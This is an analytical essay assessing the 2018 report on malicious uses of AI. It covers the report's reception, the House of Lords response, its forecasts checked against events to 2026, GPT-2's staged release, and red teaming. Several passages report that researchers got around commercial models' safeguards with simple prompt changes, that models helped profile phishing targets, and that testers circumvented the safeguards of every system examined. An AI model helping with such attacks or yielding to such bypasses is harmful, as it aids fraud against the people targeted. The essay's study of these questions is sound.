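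The authors could have asked workshop participants for rough probabilities, which later readers could have scored for accuracy. They had brought three dozen knowledgeable people together for two days and asked some of them to vote on countermeasures. They could reply that they knew of no documented attack using AI and so had no frequencies to work from, but they still offered a rough ranking when they judged the most destructive attacks the least likely.

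The same critic suspected that the recommendations were partly a bid for research money. That is an unfair description of the four printed recommendations, none of which mentions funding, although long lists of open questions like the report's tend to create work for the people who write them.

### Whether to publish less

Press coverage simplified the report's questions about openness. According to one article, which the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, the dangers were so great that some AI research "may need to be kept secret". DW reported that Brundage told reporters the authors had "ended up with a lot more questions than answers".

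Some experts doubted that anyone could foresee misuse well enough to control it. Alan Smeaton, a professor at Dublin City University, told Silicon Republic that the report was "really valuable" but that regulating the uses of AI was impossible, because nobody could anticipate what people would do with a new technology. His objection applies equally to pre-publication risk assessment, which also depends on predicting how people will use a technology. Smeaton thought it more practical to regulate the personal data that AI systems depend on, as the European Union was about to do under its General Data Protection Regulation.

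The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had meanwhile been collecting opinions on the same question. In November 2017, members visited Cambridge and met researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the workshop's organisers. According to the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the researchers said that their colleagues in AI were often naive about how others could use their work. They suggested withholding around 1% of research, where the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits.

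The committee put this idea to two specialists. Mark Briers, who directed the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that researchers had a duty to avoid "obvious misuse", but he wanted guidelines instead of fixed rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which had produced both illegal guns and major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed and mentioned "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report flaws privately. Neither endorsed a ban on publishing particular kinds of research.

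Public objections from the report's authors or other workshop attendees are hard to find. The authors had already admitted in print that they disagreed, so a dissenter had less to correct.

### The House of Lords and the British government

Officials had discussed the misuse of AI before the report came out. Brundage and colleagues cite an American congressional hearing, a workshop that the White House organised and a Department of Homeland Security report. When one of the authors asked Admiral Mike Rogers, the director of the US National Security Agency, about AI in cybersecurity, he replied, "It is not the if, it's only the when to me." Later official interest in the subject is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence unless the officials cited it.

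The House of Lords committee made minor use of the Oxford report. *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018, opens with an imaginary day in the near future. The reader gets an email that seems to come from a partner, asking for bank login details, and wonders how the spammers copied the partner's writing style so well. A footnote cites the Oxford report for the claim that AI could automate spear phishing. The committee consulted the Oxford report on 1 March, twelve days before the House ordered the committee's report to be printed, so there was little time to do more with it.

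The committee's discussion of criminal misuse takes up about three of more than 180 pages and relies on evidence other than the Oxford report. For spear phishing, the committee cited a separate written submission from the Future of Humanity Institute. The idea of withholding research came from the Cambridge visit, three months before the Oxford report appeared. The people around the workshop seem to have influenced the committee more through direct contact than through the report.

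Both reports also mention the same poll of visitors to Black Hat, a computer security conference. Brundage and colleagues write that 62% expected attackers to use AI within the next 12 months, whereas the committee writes that 62% believed hackers were already using machine learning.

The committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse money to AI researchers unless their applications explained how others might misuse the work and what the applicants would do to prevent it. This went further than anything in the Oxford report, since it would have let funders enforce what Brundage and colleagues had only urged researchers to do. The committee was also surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim cybersecurity strategy discussed the opportunities of AI but not the risks, and asked for the final version to cover both.

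The UK Government replied in June 2018. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money, agreed with the recommendation on grants but said its reviewers already considered ethical issues. It would deal with concerns about AI through those existing processes and announced no new condition for applicants. On cybersecurity, the government welcomed the committee's advice and promised that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would consider it.

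## Checking the report against events up to 2026

The report covered the five years to February 2023, a period that ended less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Much of what it described became common only later, so a fair check should look at both February 2023 and 2025–2026.

Brundage and colleagues often wrote that something "may" or "could" happen, which makes many of their statements hard to refute. Scoring the forecasts requires a stricter test. A reasonable one is a documented attack before the deadline, by somebody who meant harm, in which AI did work that a person would otherwise have done. Researchers' experiments don't count, because those already existed in 2018. The test is imperfect because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators often can't tell AI's work from a person's.

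| Subject | Wording in 2018 | What would pass by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Attackers "might also gain the ability to engage in mass spear phishing" | Criminals send tailored messages in bulk without researching each victim by hand |
| Hacking | Attacks using machine learning were likely "in the wild soon" | AI does some of the work in a real attack |
| Faked voice and video | "No obvious reason" why imitated voices could not match real recordings | A fake deceives a fraud victim or a significant number of voters |
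| Drones and robots | Autonomy makes possible "very large-scale attacks using robots" | A group other than a state attacks with machines that find their own targets |

Only the hacking forecast calls anything likely.

### Spear phishing

The report had suggested that fraudsters might no longer need to speak their victims' language. This was true by early 2023, when language models could write fluent emails in many languages. Good evidence of fully automated spear phishing came later. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies from 2023 in which models still needed a person's help to match human experts.

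For their own experiment, the researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing until afterwards. They divided the participants at random into four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

| Email | Clicked |
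|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, adapted from real spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

For the two AI groups, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and compiled a profile. A language model then wrote an email tailored to that profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

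With about 25 people in a group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points, so the three higher rates are effectively the same. The gap between them and 12% is too large to be luck. However, the experts could have done more, since they wrote one email to suit everyone in their group, whereas the AI tailored each message. The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied, which made them easier to find, and the link led to a survey, so nobody lost money by clicking. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study of text messages, had only 25 targets and measured whether they said they would click.

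Crime statistics don't show whether AI has increased phishing. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but complaints had already reached that level in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The forecast got the direction right, but the capability arrived a year or more after the deadline. It is still unclear how much money criminals have made from it. Defenders have also gained from AI. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones, though it was tested on only 18 of those.

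### Hacking

In January 2023 the security company Check Point described posts on criminal forums in which people showed off malicious code they had written with ChatGPT. This is just enough to count the forecast as correct, although the code was unimpressive and a strict judge might want proof that somebody had used it on a victim.

The evidence since then is much stronger. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in 2024, and the early ones described state-linked groups using its models for research, translation and help with code. By 2025 Anthropic was reporting intrusions in which its model had done much of the technical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treated use by criminals and states as established, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The companies choose which cases to publish and see only what happens on their own services, so their reports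 leave out attackers who run downloaded models.

In the cases that the AI companies reported, attackers mostly used general-purpose assistants that millions of other people were using for ordinary work. Brundage and colleagues had emphasised a different kind of attack. They expected attackers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program might, for instance, submit many variants of a malicious file to a service that runs more than 60 security tools, and keep whichever got through.

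### Faked voices and faces

Fraud with imitated voices occurred within the period the report considered. In 2019 criminals reportedly used a synthetic version of a chief executive's voice to persuade a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In the best-known later case, in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. The Arup fraud was cruder, since the police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance.

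Political fakes had less effect than the report's readers might have feared. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was clumsy and few people seem to have believed it. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged phone calls to New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

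By the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. Nieman Lab (November 2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. Fortune (October 2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Of 220 videos researchers had found by 11 October, more than 70% did not disclose their use of AI.

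The $187 million doesn't measure malicious use, because it includes spending on harmless material such as a computer-generated picture of a factory, as well as the kind of deception the report warned about, such as an invented speech by an opponent. Spending also doesn't show that anybody changed their vote. The report's political chapter concentrated on bots, intelligence agencies and authoritarian governments, while much of the synthetic material in 2026 came from domestic campaigns that paid to show it.

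Fake pornography is a more serious omission. Brundage and colleagues discussed it mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video. Fake pornography has since become one of the most common abuses of the technology, and its victims suffer whether or not anyone believes the images are real.

### Drones and robots

This forecast was the least accurate. By early 2023 armed groups in several countries were attacking with drones, but as far as the public record shows, a person steered them or programmed their route beforehand. By 2025 both state armies fighting in Ukraine had drones that could follow a target on their own over the last stretch of a flight, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. But even in 2026 it is hard to find well-documented attacks in which a terrorist or criminal group let a machine identify its own victim, and nothing like the murder by cleaning robot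 seems to have happened.

One likely reason is that a human pilot is cheap and works well enough, which supports Malik's 2018 argument that terrorists prefer simple methods. Brundage and colleagues had also cautioned that much of robotics was advancing far more slowly than image recognition. Their expectation that attack would outpace defence has proved more accurate, because a cheap drone can still force a defender to spend far more on stopping it. As they acknowledged, this difference in cost has little to do with AI.

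Criminals and armies would have done all this without the report. If any of the 26 authors has since scored the forecasts, the result is not well known. Their published reflections on OpenAI's GPT-2, where some of them had to apply their own proposals, are easier to find.

### GPT-2: the authors try their own proposal

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, almost exactly a year after the report came out. It was a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and it had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

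GPT-2 was erratic. On familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI was not sure that withholding the full model was right, and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss what to publish.

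The connection with the workshop is unusually direct. Amodei, Clark and Brundage, who had joined OpenAI by then, were among the announcement's seven authors, and Dafoe and Crootof commented on drafts. Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the report's lead author was "heavily involved" in the decision. OpenAI might have held the model back anyway, since it had predicted in its charter of April 2018 that security concerns would reduce what it published. But the charter appeared two months after the report, and OpenAI employed three of the report's authors, so the charter is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without them.

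The EFF, which had co-released the 2018 report, was among the sharpest critics. It complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment of them. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", arguing that no company could fix the public's willingness to believe false news and that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

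In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article for The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. He argued that secrecy may be the only protection against a bomb, but that deception loses most of its power once people know about it. Like Malik, he gave Photoshop as an example. He accepted that a short delay with a fixed end might sometimes be sensible. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

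Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would take 80 rented graphics processors and a month, at a cost of about $50,000, and that mistakes might double that. A small organisation couldn't afford this, but a government that wanted to influence an election could. He welcomed OpenAI's delay in releasing the model because it gave people time to prepare, but he worried that defenders without money would have no model to study. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

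In May OpenAI decided on a staged release and began sharing the larger versions with selected researchers. It published the third version in August and the last in November.

| 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about misuse on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
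| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

The partners tested some of the guesses. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 articles. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The results suggested that the original worry was reasonable.

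Detection was disappointing. OpenAI built a program that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones.

OpenAI released the full model partly because readers found it only slightly more credible than the previous version, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But this reasoning would let a company reach any level of danger in small steps, as long as each version was only a little more convincing than the last. By November other organisations had released larger models, so holding back the last version protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to the plan to give the field a complete test case.

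MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019) reported several opinions of the staged release. Peter Eckersley, a co-author of the 2018 report, called it "a useful experiment". He had moved from the EFF to the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, thought that secrecy had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying. In response to the general complaint that OpenAI was overreacting, Clark said that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them.

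OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 set an example. Hugging Face, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, explicitly adopted similar approaches that year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which Brundage and Clark co-wrote, described the method for others to use. But OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so nine months without apparent misuse could not show whether a staged release would contain a dangerous model.

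### Paid access and open weights

OpenAI did not publish its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 customers used it through the company's servers, under terms and limits, which was effectively central access licensing. OpenAI gave control over misuse as one reason, along with its need for revenue and the difficulty of running so large a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still offer their strongest models this way. Brundage and colleagues had taken the idea from services that companies were already selling, and a business that spends heavily on training a model has little reason to give it away, so the industry would probably have adopted this approach without their report.

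Central access has brought some of the hoped-for benefits. Providers can close a criminal's account, and they can publish threat reports only because they can see how customers use the models. But as the report anticipated, central access has not reliably stopped fraudsters' requests. Heiding and colleagues got past the safeguards on commercial models by making simple changes to their instructions, and the models never refused to research a target.

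Open-weight models limit this approach, because nobody can close the account of a person who has downloaded a model or limit how fast they use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an early example from 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights (the trained parameters). Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and were some months behind the best paid models.

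Brundage and colleagues asked how long outsiders would take to catch up. A few months may be enough for a software maker to fix known flaws, but not for the public to stop trusting familiar voices on the phone.

### Red teaming becomes routine

Red teaming, the measure that workshop participants liked best, is now ordinary practice. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published nearly 39,000 attempts by paid workers to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Their co-authors included Amodei, Askell and Clark, who had all taken part in the Oxford workshop. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would have both employees and outsiders attack their models. The European Union's AI Act later required adversarial testing of the most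 capable general-purpose models.

The workshop deserves a little credit for the spread of red teaming. Brundage and Avin recommended it again in a larger report in 2020, and several participants went on to jobs where they could help introduce it. But computer security specialists had used the method for decades, and any company that sells a chatbot to the public soon learns that users will try to break it. Red teaming would very likely have spread without the workshop, perhaps a little later.

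In 2018 Brundage and colleagues left open whether testing exercises could find most serious flaws. Experience since then has not been encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Companies fix the flaws that testers find, but the next group usually finds others.

### Formal verification

The participants' doubts about proving that AI systems behave as intended have held up so far. Researchers can prove limited properties of some neural networks, such as that no small change to a particular image will make the network misclassify it. Brundage and colleagues cited early work of this kind. But nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never help a fraudster, because nobody has defined "help a fraudster" in precise mathematical terms.

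AI has since become very good at proving properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. Verifying seL4, one of the workshop report's examples of what formal verification could do, had taken 20 person-years. The new proofs have limits. For example, one shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size.

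Claude wrote these proofs about ordinary software, not about itself, and the participants had never thought ordinary software impossible to verify. Proofs that are easier to produce could still help defenders a great deal, since many attacks begin with the kind of bug that a proof rules out. They would not have helped Jackie, because the security robot in her story already ran on a verified kernel and the criminals stole her password.
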